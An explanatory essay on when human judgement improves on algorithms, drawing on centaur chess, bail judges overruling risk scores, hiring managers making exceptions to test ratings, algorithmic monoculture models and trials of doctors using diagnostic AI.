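Tyler Cowen used freestyle chess as a model for the future of work in his 2013 book *Average Is Over*. In an interview quoted in Farnam Street's article about the book, also titled *Average Is Over*, he says that very good players are too tempted to override the computer. The best teams, he says, are modest about their own judgement and good at asking questions. They run two or three engines and look more closely at positions where the engines disagree.

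Cowen writes that he would defer to Shredder, one of the engines, in most situations. He thinks he is most likely to override it successfully in complex strategic positions, in some endgames, when it plays a questionable opening, or when it overvalues winning material. Even then, he cannot always tell whether he has found something the engine missed or has miscalculated. According to a passage from the book on Optum's website, the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura boasted that his brain was better than Rybka "on six out of seven days of the week", and did poorly at freestyle.

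Much of what people contributed to a centaur was deciding which program to defer to and which to override. *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?* (2018), a post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, explains that their original role was to settle disagreements between programs. A player might know that Fritz was better in closed endgames and Houdini in defence, and would side with one or the other accordingly.

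Comparing engines gave teams a signal of where an engine might be wrong, which most people who override an algorithm lack. Suppose two engines choose the same move on 36 of a game's 40 turns. The team can play those moves at once and spend most of its time on the other four, where at least one engine may have missed something. The skill lies in knowing how engines fail, and an amateur who has spent years running engines against each other may know this at least as well as a grandmaster.

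### How accurate the teams' moves were

A tournament result also depends on pairings, and in online events on whose connection fails, so Kenneth Regan, an expert on computer chess, examined the moves themselves. Regan (2013), in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, compared 850 performances from the eight tournaments with 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. Each performance included at least 100 moves. About half of the engine performances came from computer championships and the rest from long test matches by a group called CEGT. Regan had a newer engine, Stockfish 4, analyse every game and then ranked the performances on three measures:

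- how often the move played was the one Stockfish would have chosen;
- the average error per move, meaning how much worse the move was than Stockfish's choice, by Stockfish's own evaluation;
- the same error adjusted for how far ahead one side already was, because players make larger errors in lopsided positions.

The two samples were nearly equal in size, so freestyle teams would take about half of the top places if they were no better than engines. On the first measure, they took 8 of the top 10, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. But on both measures of error, they took slightly fewer than half.

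Regan puts this down to the CEGT matches, in which engines made smaller errors than in the championships. Those matches allowed two hours for the first 40 moves, considerably more than freestyle teams had, so the teams may have nearly kept up with less time. There is also a less flattering possibility. If a move that matches Stockfish's choice counts as having no error, then

average error = share of moves that differ × average cost of those moves

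A team that departs from the best move 30% of the time and loses 0.20 pawns each time has an average error of 0.06 pawns per move, the same as an engine that departs from it 40% of the time and loses 0.15. The teams may therefore have departed from the best move less often but lost more each time, as one would expect if a few of their overrides were bad. Regan's rankings don't show which explanation is right.

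Regan's earlier version of the study judged moves with Rybka 3. Many of the teams had played with older versions of Rybka, so some of the agreement might have arisen because the engines were related. He later switched to Stockfish, which in those years existed only as an ancestor called Glaurung. A harder problem is that the comparison did not hold the engine or the computer fixed, so a team with better hardware than the engines in the other sample would seem to play better whatever the people did. The rankings also describe the best performances and are little guide to the typical team. They are decent evidence that the best centaurs of 2005 to 2008 were at least as good as the best engines, but weaker evidence that people were the reason.

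### Who did well with an engine

*Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) followed the same 112 players through three kinds of tournament between 2000 and 2017. In conventional tournaments, they played without help. In centaur tournaments, they could consult an engine at any time. In engine tournaments, they chose and tuned an engine that then played by itself.

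In conventional games, a chess rating one standard deviation higher (about 183 points) raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points and lowered the chance of losing by about 16. This effect nearly disappeared in centaur and engine games. Engine strength didn't predict results either, probably because everyone could get a good engine. Some of the best were free, others cost about $60, and free engines soon adopted better methods when someone invented them.

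A player's past record with engines predicted results. In centaur games, players whose record was one standard deviation better were 7.6 percentage points more likely to win. In engine games, a better record went with fewer losses, but that finding rests on only 122 games. Players who were good at ordinary chess were no better at centaur chess, and they seemed to be slightly worse at engine chess. Krakowski and colleagues found the backgrounds of 12 of the 20 tournament winners. Ten had studied computer science, data science or software engineering, and only six had an official chess rating. Those six ratings averaged 1,994, just below "expert" level in American chess.

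Predicting results from earlier results of the same kind is somewhat circular, so the researchers also looked at how many different engines a player had used. Players who had used more engines lost fewer centaur games. The number of games played made no difference, so practice alone does not seem to explain the skill. Hardware might explain part of the consistency in players' results, since someone with access to a 32-processor machine one year may well have it the next, and the study did not control for that. Still, the same people tended to keep doing well, as the competition argument requires.

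The argument also depends on losers dropping out or copying the winners. In 2005 the average player in a centaur tournament was rated 2,462, close to the 2,487 average in the sample's conventional tournaments. By 2014 the centaur average was 1,928. Krakowski and colleagues think that strong players left because their strength had stopped being useful there, and they found that chess strength was already unrelated to centaur skill in the early years, before most of the strong players had left. Copying was harder because rivals could download the winner's engine but not the winner's way of using it. The researchers could not find a single explanation of exactly how people add value in engine tournaments, perhaps because players keep their settings secret.

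### Engines that stopped needing help

The writer Gwern Branwen objects that this was never a sound basis for optimism about human work. He argues that engines were obviously going to keep improving, and that people could help them for barely a decade in chess and a year at best in the board game Go. After that, a human partner became a liability. Jason Collins makes a related point in Behavioral Scientist, arguing that nearly everyone would do better not to overrule a program rated 3300. Even successful freestyle players overruled their engines only a handful of times a game, and Collins doubts that many people in other fields could learn such restraint.

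Cowen had raised the possibility in his book. In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), he reported that players were already debating whether people still added anything in 90-minute games. Most thought that a person needed time to improve on an engine, and that in a fast game human input might be noise or even harmful. At a day per move, people still helped. Cowen also saw that disagreements between engines would get harder to settle. As engines approach perfection, they have fewer recognisable weaknesses, so a person has to look deeper to find a serious disagreement and then has less idea which engine to trust.

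Kasparov was more confident, and told Cowen in 2017 that a person with several programs could undoubtedly still beat the strongest single one. A year later Cowen called the partnership "a loser right now", but thought it might return if several engines as strong as DeepMind's AlphaZero disagreed with one another. Strong engines built on different principles did appear, and choosing between them became useful again, but Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) reports that a program now makes the choice. The Spectator's *Man and machine* describes how Nakamura, by then the world's second-ranked player, lost a series of fast games 14–2 to an engine that started each game without one of its knights.

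Correspondence chess is the fairest test of what people can still add, because players have days to consider each move and the rules allow engines. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) how he used to beat opponents who also had engines. In one game, both a book on the opening and the engines of the time recommended castling, which left White a pawn ahead. Edwards saw that the resulting endgame was a draw because Black could set up a permanent blockade, too many moves ahead for the engines to calculate. So he overrode the engines, moved a rook instead, and reached an endgame that he could win.

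Such chances had become very rare by the time of Edwards's championship. In the final, he tried a slow plan that he thought the engines could not calculate, and spent 37 moves inducing his opponent to advance one pawn. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules treat as a draw. He won the title with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses.

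Since then, decisive games have nearly disappeared. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) puts the share of draws at about 98% in many tournaments. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) states that 54% of the games in the current world championship final had finished by August 2026, all as draws.

These results support the critics on the main point, since people with days to think can hardly ever turn their judgement into a win. But they don't show that people make engines worse, at least in slow games, because a harmful override would tend to produce a loss and almost nobody is losing. These players probably seldom depart from their engines in a way that matters. Some may even find slightly better moves than their rivals, but this wouldn't show in the score when a competent engine can hold the draw anyway.

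A 98% draw rate also leaves few wins for competition to reward. In a tournament where 13 players each meet the other 12 once, only one or two of the 78 games will have a winner on average. If those wins are spread randomly, nearly four players in five will draw every game. The organisers of a tournament of exactly this size, which began in November 2025, are therefore trying a different scoring system. A win counts 5–0 and an even draw 2–2, but a player who draws with more material on the board gets 3–1. One reader objected that the player with less material sometimes has the better position. Material is a proxy for playing well, and players who get points for it may start to protect their pieces even when another move would be better.

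### Why competition could teach this lesson

In 2005, competition in chess favoured people who knew when an engine was likely to be wrong and which other engine to consult. It has since come to favour people who leave the engine alone, a change that happened sooner in fast games than in slow ones. A player who had learned in 2005 to intervene a few times per game would have had to unlearn the habit within about ten years. As the competition argument holds, no one needed to work out the right amount of deference in advance, but players did have to keep testing it.

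They could do so because every chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, which gives a team feedback even when it follows a bad hunch. The rules fix the objective and no one disputes it, so a team that wins more has done better. The same players meet repeatedly, so differences in skill can show despite luck. Losing does little harm, so people can experiment.

Chess players can also check single decisions. It is hard to tell from the result of a game which of its 40 moves was the mistake, but a stronger engine can evaluate each move later. Edwards did this with his own cherished old games and found serious errors in almost all of them.

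Open-ended domains lack most of this. A town council, for instance, chooses a design for the main square perhaps once in a generation. It will never see the rejected designs built, and its members may disagree about whether the square is for markets, traffic or sitting in the sun. If the council overrides an algorithm's recommendation, it has no stronger engine with which to check afterwards whether that was a mistake. The town may well compete with its neighbours for visitors and shops, but it could win or lose them for many other reasons, so the council wouldn't learn much from either outcome about when to trust its own taste.

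## Bail judges and hiring managers who overrule a score

Bail judges and hiring managers have a clearer objective than a town council choosing a design for its square. A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, based mainly on whether the defendant would miss a court date or commit a new offence. A manager hiring for a call centre wants people who will do the work and stay. Many judges and managers now see an algorithm's score before they decide, and they can usually overrule it.

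But judges and managers get selective feedback, as the parole board did, because nobody sees what jailed defendants or rejected applicants would have done if released or hired. That also makes it hard for researchers to tell whether judges and managers have learned when to override a score.

### How to score a judge who jails people

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them, or 15%, miss a hearing or commit a new offence. A formula would also release 80, made up of 70 of the same people, including 9 of those 12, and 10 whom the judge jailed. The formula's rate would be 11% (9 in 80) if none of those 10 did either, and 24% (19 in 80) if all of them did. The court has no record of what those 10 would have done if released, so its records can't be used to tell whether the judge or the formula chose better.

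In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. They could not observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Under the most and least favourable assumptions about that behaviour, the share of judges who did worse than the formula could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

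The court's rota helps solve this problem. The court sits day and night, and defendants get whichever judge is on shift, so among people arrested at the same time and place, which judge hears a case is more or less random. Economists call this quasi-random assignment. Every judge therefore sees about the same mix of defendants, but some judges are much more lenient than others. The lenient judges' cases show what happens when the kind of people a strict judge would jail are released.

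Angelova and colleagues estimated how often the defendants whom the formula would release would commit misconduct if all of them were released. If one judge released nearly all of them, that judge's results were a good estimate for the whole group. Where no judge went that far, the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share of the group that the judge released, fitted a straight line and extended it to 100%. For example, if judges who release 80% of the group see misconduct in 12% of cases, and judges who release 90% see it in 13%, the line reaches 14% at full release. The researchers did this for a range of cut-offs on the score so that they could compare each judge with the formula at that judge's own release rate, and no judge would count as a bad predictor merely for being strict.

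The method depends on extending the line correctly. Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line often had to be extended only slightly. As a check, the researchers stopped the line at the most lenient judge and assumed whatever was most favorable to the judges about the remaining defendants. This lowered their main estimate only from 90% to 87%.

### The 90% and the 10%

The judges received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. Each came from a simple points system based on factors such as the defendant's age and past convictions. The formula recommended jail for anyone with the top score for new arrests, which was about 16% of cases, and release for the rest. Judges released 54% of the people it would have jailed and jailed 12% of the people it would have released. The judges mostly decided from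 the report, before a hearing that generally lasted less than five minutes.

For 90% of the judges, misconduct would have been lower if the formula had chosen the same share of defendants to release. The average difference was 2.4 percentage points, or about 300 offences a year across the city. About 69% of judges did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants. More lenient judges did not see more misconduct, as they should have if judges had been jailing the riskiest people first.

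Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the court had released everybody. That implies a rate of about 9% for the people the judges jailed, although the margin of error is wide. (Releasing everyone would still have meant more misconduct in total, because more people would have been free to commit it.)

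The finding about the formula is firmer than the one about the lottery. The estimate that 90% of judges do worse than the formula has a standard error, a measure of sampling uncertainty, of 6 percentage points. The estimate that 69% do worse than a lottery has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be below half. The 10% who did not do worse than the formula amount to about six judges, which is weak evidence that any of them really beat it. Judges who did well against the formula in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of .64 after adjusting for noise, so some judges are clearly better at this than others, even if it is uncertain how many are better than the formula. The formula was also fairly crude. Against a more sophisticated one built by machine learning, the share of judges who did worse rose to 95%.

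Angelova and colleagues compared release rates for white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. About a third of judges had a smaller racial gap than the formula did, and judges who were more accurate than the formula also tended to be fairer.

The results stayed much the same when the researchers counted only violent offences, counted only missed hearings, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. This makes it less likely that the other judges were pursuing a different aim, such as preventing violence. The law in this city also gives bail judges a single purpose, which is to release most people while keeping misconduct low. A judge may weigh several aims at sentencing, so a comparison like this one would be much harder to interpret there.

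### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the formula about as often as the others and had similar politics, legal training and years of experience. The only clear difference in background was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. With so many characteristics compared, one difference of that size could be due to chance.

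Both groups also used the facts in the formula in almost the same way. The researchers built a copy of each group, much as Goldberg had done with his clinicians, to predict the judges' decisions from those facts. The two copies performed about equally well, but the better judges beat their copy, while the other judges did worse than theirs. So the groups differed in how they used information that the formula lacked. Replacing most judges with a copy would have removed mainly noise, but replacing the better ones would have removed something useful.

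The weaker judges were particularly reluctant to release people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact predicted misconduct especially well. A charge of violence against an adult did predict misconduct, as did a court officer's note of an aggravating factor such as a threat to others, but the weaker judges were more willing than the better ones to release people with either.

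Weaker judges also became stricter after hearing the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent offence while on release. Over the next four shifts, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. The extra strictness did not detectably reduce misconduct among the people released.

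In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug and alcohol problems and finances when deciding whether to set money bail, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic facts, especially race. This suggests that some of what the better judges knew could go into a better formula, as with the pathologists' ratings of biopsy slides.

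The better judges were also about 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision as a condition of release and 9 points more likely to impose conditions about drugs or alcohol, whereas the weaker judges relied more on money bail. If treatment keeps people out of trouble, a judge who orders it will have a better record without being any better at prediction, like the selectors in Einhorn and Hogarth's model whose teaching made their choices look good. Part of the better judges' advantage may therefore come from the conditions they set rather than from knowing when a score is wrong.

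### Hiring managers who made exceptions

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studies 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service work similar to data entry or answering calls. Turnover was a constant problem. Half of those who left did so within 99 days, and they had spent their first weeks in paid training.

A testing company gave these firms an online questionnaire about applicants' skills, personality and likely behaviour at work. The company had checked which answers predicted good job performance, and it used the results to rate each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the colour but could still hire whom they liked.

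The firms introduced the test at different sites at different times, so the researchers could compare hiring with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. This compares managers who had the test with managers who did not, so it cannot show what would have happened if firms had hired by colour alone. To study that, the researchers looked at how often each manager departed from the colours.

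They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant ahead of a green one, or a red ahead of a yellow or green. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. That counts as two exceptions, because the yellow was hired ahead of two greens. Hiring both yellows would have put each ahead of three greens, for six exceptions, the most possible. The manager's exception rate is two out of six, or 33%. The average in the study was 22%.

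Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. With similar applicants at the same site, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with about 6% less time in the job. The researchers estimate that workers would stay about 15% longer at a firm whose managers made few exceptions (the 10th percentile) than at one whose managers made many (the 90th).

A manager might still have had good reasons to pass over a particular green applicant, and normally nobody could check. But some passed-over applicants were hired from the same pool in a later month, so the researchers could see how long they stayed. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. Passed-over greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, which could be chance. So the evidence against hiring reds is stronger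 than the evidence against hiring yellows. Passed-over applicants who were eventually hired may also differ from those who never were.

The firms' data did not include job offers, so a yellow applicant hired after every green one had turned the job down looks like an exception. The result held when the researchers kept only cases with at least as many greens as jobs, which makes it less likely that declined offers explain it. The study compares managers who made many exceptions with managers who made fewer, so it does not establish that every exception was a mistake. A manager who overruled the test once a year, for something as decisive as a broken leg, might have been right each time without much effect on these averages.

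Time in the job is also a proxy. It leaves out how well people work, how they treat customers and whether they left for something better. Hoffman and colleagues also had output per hour for about a quarter of hires, and they found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired faster workers. That weakens the most obvious defence of the managers, that they pick more productive people, at least for solitary work on one repeated task. The researchers caution that a manager's judgement may be worth more in complex jobs. A test that predicts long stays could also favour applicants who have nowhere better to go, which may suit an employer with high training costs but makes length of stay a poor measure of talent.

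### Does anything reward good overrides?

Little in the bail court seems to favour judges who override well. Defendants cannot choose their judge, and the better judges had no more experience than the others. We would expect them to have more if practice taught the skill or if the court kept its best predictors longest. Judges would learn slowly from practice anyway, because when a released defendant is arrested again, a different judge generally hears the new case. That judge may then become stricter with unrelated defendants. Angelova and colleagues suggest regular feedback about released defendants who got into trouble. This would inform the judge who granted the release, but it would still leave out everyone whom that judge jailed.

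Competition puts little pressure on the person who makes an exception, although a firm that makes too many bad ones will pay to train people who soon leave. The recruiters in the study generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had few chances to notice a mistake. The benefit of the colour test did grow in the months after its introduction, which may mean that managers were learning to use it. A rival's success would reveal little about its use of a hiring test, because profits depend on so many other things. It took records on 445 managers, collected by the testing company, to show that frequent exceptions went with shorter stays. Any of these firms could use such records to give managers feedback or limit their discretion, without relying on competition to correct them.

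Competition puts more direct pressure on a firm's decision to buy an algorithm at all. A firm with a better ranking of applicants will hire better people than its rivals, or at least hire them sooner, and speed alone can be reason enough to delegate. Its rivals then have a reason to buy the same algorithm.

### When every firm buys the same ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that firms can each gain by adopting a more accurate algorithm and still all end up worse off. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farms that plant a single crop, where the usual worry is that one disease could destroy it. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result is more surprising because firms can end up worse off even without a comparable disaster.

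A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two firms each want to hire one person. One candidate is outstanding, and the rest are equally ordinary. Each firm has its own interviewer, who ranks the outstanding candidate first half the time and last otherwise. The interviewers make their mistakes independently. A vendor offers an algorithm that ranks her first 70% of the time and last otherwise, but it gives every customer the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

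If both firms use their interviewers, the outstanding candidate gets a job unless both interviewers miss her, which happens 25% of the time. One of the firms therefore hires her 75% of the time, so each firm has a 37.5% chance of hiring her.

Now one firm switches to the algorithm. If it hires first, it gets her 70% of the time. If it hires second, it gets her only when the rival's interviewer misses her and the algorithm picks her, which is 50% × 70%, or 35%. Its chance is the average of the two, 52.5%, so the firm gains by switching. The rival's chance falls to 32.5%.

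The rival can improve on its 32.5% chance by switching too. Both firms then have the same list, so one of them hires her 70% of the time and each has a 35% chance. That is still worse than the 37.5% they started with, because when the algorithm misses her, neither firm has a second opinion that might catch the mistake.

| A firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate | Rival uses its interviewer | Rival uses the algorithm |
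|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its interviewer | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. Both firms would gain by agreeing to go back to their interviewers, but each would be tempted to break the agreement. The candidate is most likely to get a job, at 85%, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its interviewer.

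This is a problem for the competition argument even where feedback is good. A firm that went back to its interviewer on its own would see its hires get worse, so competition leads each firm to keep deferring. Both firms would do better if they went back together, but neither could learn this from its own results.

However, the damage occurs only when the algorithm's accuracy is within a certain range. If interviewers are right half the time, the two firms would not both adopt an algorithm that is right less than about 67% of the time, and one that is right more than 75% of the time would leave both better off than before. The loss may therefore disappear as algorithms improve.

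### What the model assumes

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's own model, candidates differ in value, all firms value them in the same way, and every ranking contains some random error. The main theorem has two conditions. One concerns two independent and equally accurate rankings, π and σ, that put different people first. Writing π₁ and π₂ for the values of the people whom π puts first and second, and σ₁ for the value of the person whom σ puts first, the condition is:

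E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

The theorem requires that when the two rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top person on either list is still better on average than the runner-up on the same list. A firm that hires second would therefore prefer a new, independent ranking to the runner-up on its rival's list. The theorem also requires that a firm hiring second does better when the firm hiring first is less accurate. If both conditions hold, then however good the interviewers are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt and that will leave them worse off.

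The theorem covers two firms with one vacancy each, candidates who accept any offer they get, and interviewers whose errors are independent. Independence is a generous assumption, since the clinicians who read drawings shared most of their errors even though they had separate practices. If two firms' interviewers have the same prejudices, the firms lose less by replacing them with one algorithm.

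The result also depends on the kind of error. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. But Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example with 15 candidates and a different pattern of error in which a firm does better by using the same ranking as its rival. In Plackett–Luce, another standard model, it makes no difference whether firms share a ranking.

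Where there is a loss, it may be small. In one example with three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire was .551 with the algorithm and .552 with interviewers, on a scale from 0 to 1. In another, with two firms and three candidates, the loss was about 4%. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, extend the analysis to any number of firms and sources of advice. They prove that firms acting in their own interest always achieve at least half of the best possible total value, as long as each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If the rankings are so biased that they tend to put worse candidates first, firms can lose nearly all of that value.

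### Do the errors coincide in practice?

Buying from different vendors may not do much to protect firms from this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on a large set of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

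The same researchers had 20 models rate how well résumés suited job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate a job market. When firms used language models, the worst hires came when every firm used the same randomly chosen model, as the theory predicts. The best hires came when firms used the latest models from several companies. These models shared more errors than a random mix did, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it. This is only modest evidence about hiring, because the latest models in the study date from 2024 and the standard for a good hire was a person's rating of the résumé, not how the applicant did in the job.

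*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data on about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all of which used the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played a set of online games. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database, and the model then recommended applicants who played like the staff. Because the employer had chosen those staff, the model could repeat any mistakes the employer's managers had been making in hiring.

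Of the people who applied for ten jobs through pymetrics, 4% were recommended for none, which is more than independent decisions would produce. In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 jobs to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The researchers also reanalysed an experiment that had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, and found that those rejections did follow the pattern of independent decisions. The two sets of data differ in other ways, including country and job level.

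These figures show that firms' decisions coincide, which could happen without shared errors, since two excellent interviewers would also turn down many of the same people. Bommasani and colleagues did not measure how well the people hired performed, so we can't tell from their data whether employers lost anything by sharing a vendor. The applicants who were turned away everywhere may have lost a good deal either way.

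Raghavan has since argued that critics overstate the danger. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that a shared ranking need not reduce the number of jobs. If one firm hires the top candidate, the runner-up is first in line at the next firm. They accept that several independent algorithms can hold more information than a single one of equal accuracy. But a vendor could combine those algorithms into one ranking, which might do at least as well as the separate ones. They leave open whether a vendor could do this in practice.

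Firms that share a score don't all have to use it in the same way. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) models firms that share one score. If each firm simply interviews the top candidates, several pursue the same few people and some interviews are wasted. The firms' combined result can improve greatly if they take account of what their rivals will do. A firm might then have a good reason to depart from the algorithm's recommendation and interview someone further down the list, because that person is less likely to get another offer. This is true even if the firm agrees with the ranking and has no information that the algorithm lacks.

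Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the further objection that a shared algorithm tends to favour familiar kinds of candidate. When firms use many different algorithms, some firm will probably take a chance on an unusual applicant, and others can learn from how that person does. If every firm uses the same algorithm, they may all turn down the same unusual applicants. Selective feedback would then limit what the whole market could learn, not just each employer, because no competitor would have the missing evidence.

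## Doctors who work with diagnostic AI

Doctors get better feedback on some decisions than bail judges or hiring managers do. If a radiologist suspects cancer on a mammogram, a biopsy usually shows within days whether it is there. If the radiologist clears a woman, she may still be diagnosed with cancer before her next screening. A screening service can therefore learn something about the women it cleared, whereas a court never learns how the people it jailed would have behaved if released.

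Other medical decisions can rarely be confirmed as right or wrong. Suppose an 88-year-old woman with heart failure and early dementia has a bowel tumour. An operation might give her two more years, or it might leave her bedridden and confused for the few months she has. A biopsy can show whether the tumour is cancer, but not whether to operate. Nobody will see how the other choice would have turned out, and two patients in her position could reasonably want different things.

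Psychiatric diagnoses are also hard to verify because no scan or blood test shows whether a patient has major depression. Clinicians instead compare the patient's symptoms with a written list of criteria. When the American Psychiatric Association tested its manual DSM-5, two clinicians interviewed each patient separately. Their agreement on major depression was only .28, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement (Regier et al., 2013). An algorithm could learn to predict clinicians' diagnoses, but no later test would show whether those diagnoses were right.

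### Trials of doctors with AI

The Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening used one of the firmest standards. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. Lund University explains that the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious findings for them. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the rates of interval cancer, which appears between screenings, as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women against 93. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that screening with AI was no worse. Screening with AI also detected a larger share of the cancers, raised no more false alarms and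 took less of the radiologists' time.

MASAI had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on it. (Even a biopsy leaves something open, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient.)

Trials of large language models often compare doctors alone, doctors with AI, and AI alone, but mostly on written cases. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an early trial, became well known for a disappointing result. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, the 50 doctors had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

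Some of the same researchers then tried a version of GPT-4 instructed to diagnose each case itself, compare its answer with the doctor's and comment on the differences. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see the AI's answer either before or after giving their own. Doctors who saw it first scored 85%. The others scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's answer. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the assisted doctors' scores, but that average comes from only 30 answers.

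Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, studied a harder task, which was to decide what to do for a patient. They built cases from questions that doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. In April 2026, 101 American generalists each wrote plans for six of them, two with ordinary references, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. The score combined precision, the share of a plan's recommendations that were appropriate, with recall, the share of the appropriate actions that the plan included:

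score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Doctors did better with AI than with ordinary references, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone. Severe errors counted 24 times as much as mild ones. A plan with 90% precision and 60% recall would score 72%, and raising its recall to 80% would raise the score to 85%.

A doctor who treated these systems' advice as complete would have risked severe harm to the patient in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, mostly because the advice left out something important. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

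In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors who treat skin disease each answered 16 exam questions. They chose an answer, saw the AI's answer with the guideline and textbook passages it cited, and could then change their own. They were right 70.8% of the time at first and 82.6% afterwards. The published counts imply that the AI was right 87.5% of the time.

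| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% | Mostly two doctors' opinions |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% | Exam answer key |
| Wu and colleagues | Lowest | Higher | Higher still for many systems | Ratings by three doctors, mostly specialists |

In each trial AI improved the doctors' scores, but there is no sign in any of them that the doctors improved on the AI.

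### Refusing good advice and accepting bad

In the skin study, the doctors lost accuracy among the 219 of 736 decisions where either the doctor's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both.

| | AI right, doctor wrong at first | Doctor right at first, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor went with the AI | 110 | 17 |
| Doctor did not | 61 | 31 |
| Total | 171 | 48 |

The doctors rejected 36% of the correct advice and accepted 35% of the wrong advice, so they were about equally prone to both mistakes. But because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong, they got 61 answers wrong by rejecting correct advice and only 17 by accepting wrong advice.

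The doctors overrode the AI 92 times in these disagreements and were right in 31, about a third. They had some insight into when to override it, doing so in 65% of the cases where they were right and 36% of the cases where the AI was right. Most of their overrides were still wrong because the AI was right in 3.6 times as many of these disagreements as the doctors were.

The cited passages made the doctors more willing to follow the AI, whether or not it was right. When the AI was wrong, doctors gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought at least one passage supported the AI's answer, but in only 2 of 25 if they thought none did. Weak-looking citations were not a reliable reason to override the AI, though. When doctors thought no passage supported its answer, they also rejected 33 of the 50 correct answers, so their overrides were wrong more often than right. These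 numbers are small, and no group simply answered each question twice, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again.

Wu and colleagues also found that doctors often left out good advice from GPT-5.4. If they had added everything it suggested to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' plans or the answers GPT-5.4 gave them. So the doctors knew things that the AI's answers lacked. Still, the scoring favours long plans because it penalises leaving out anything important, even if the doctor thought it too obvious to write down.

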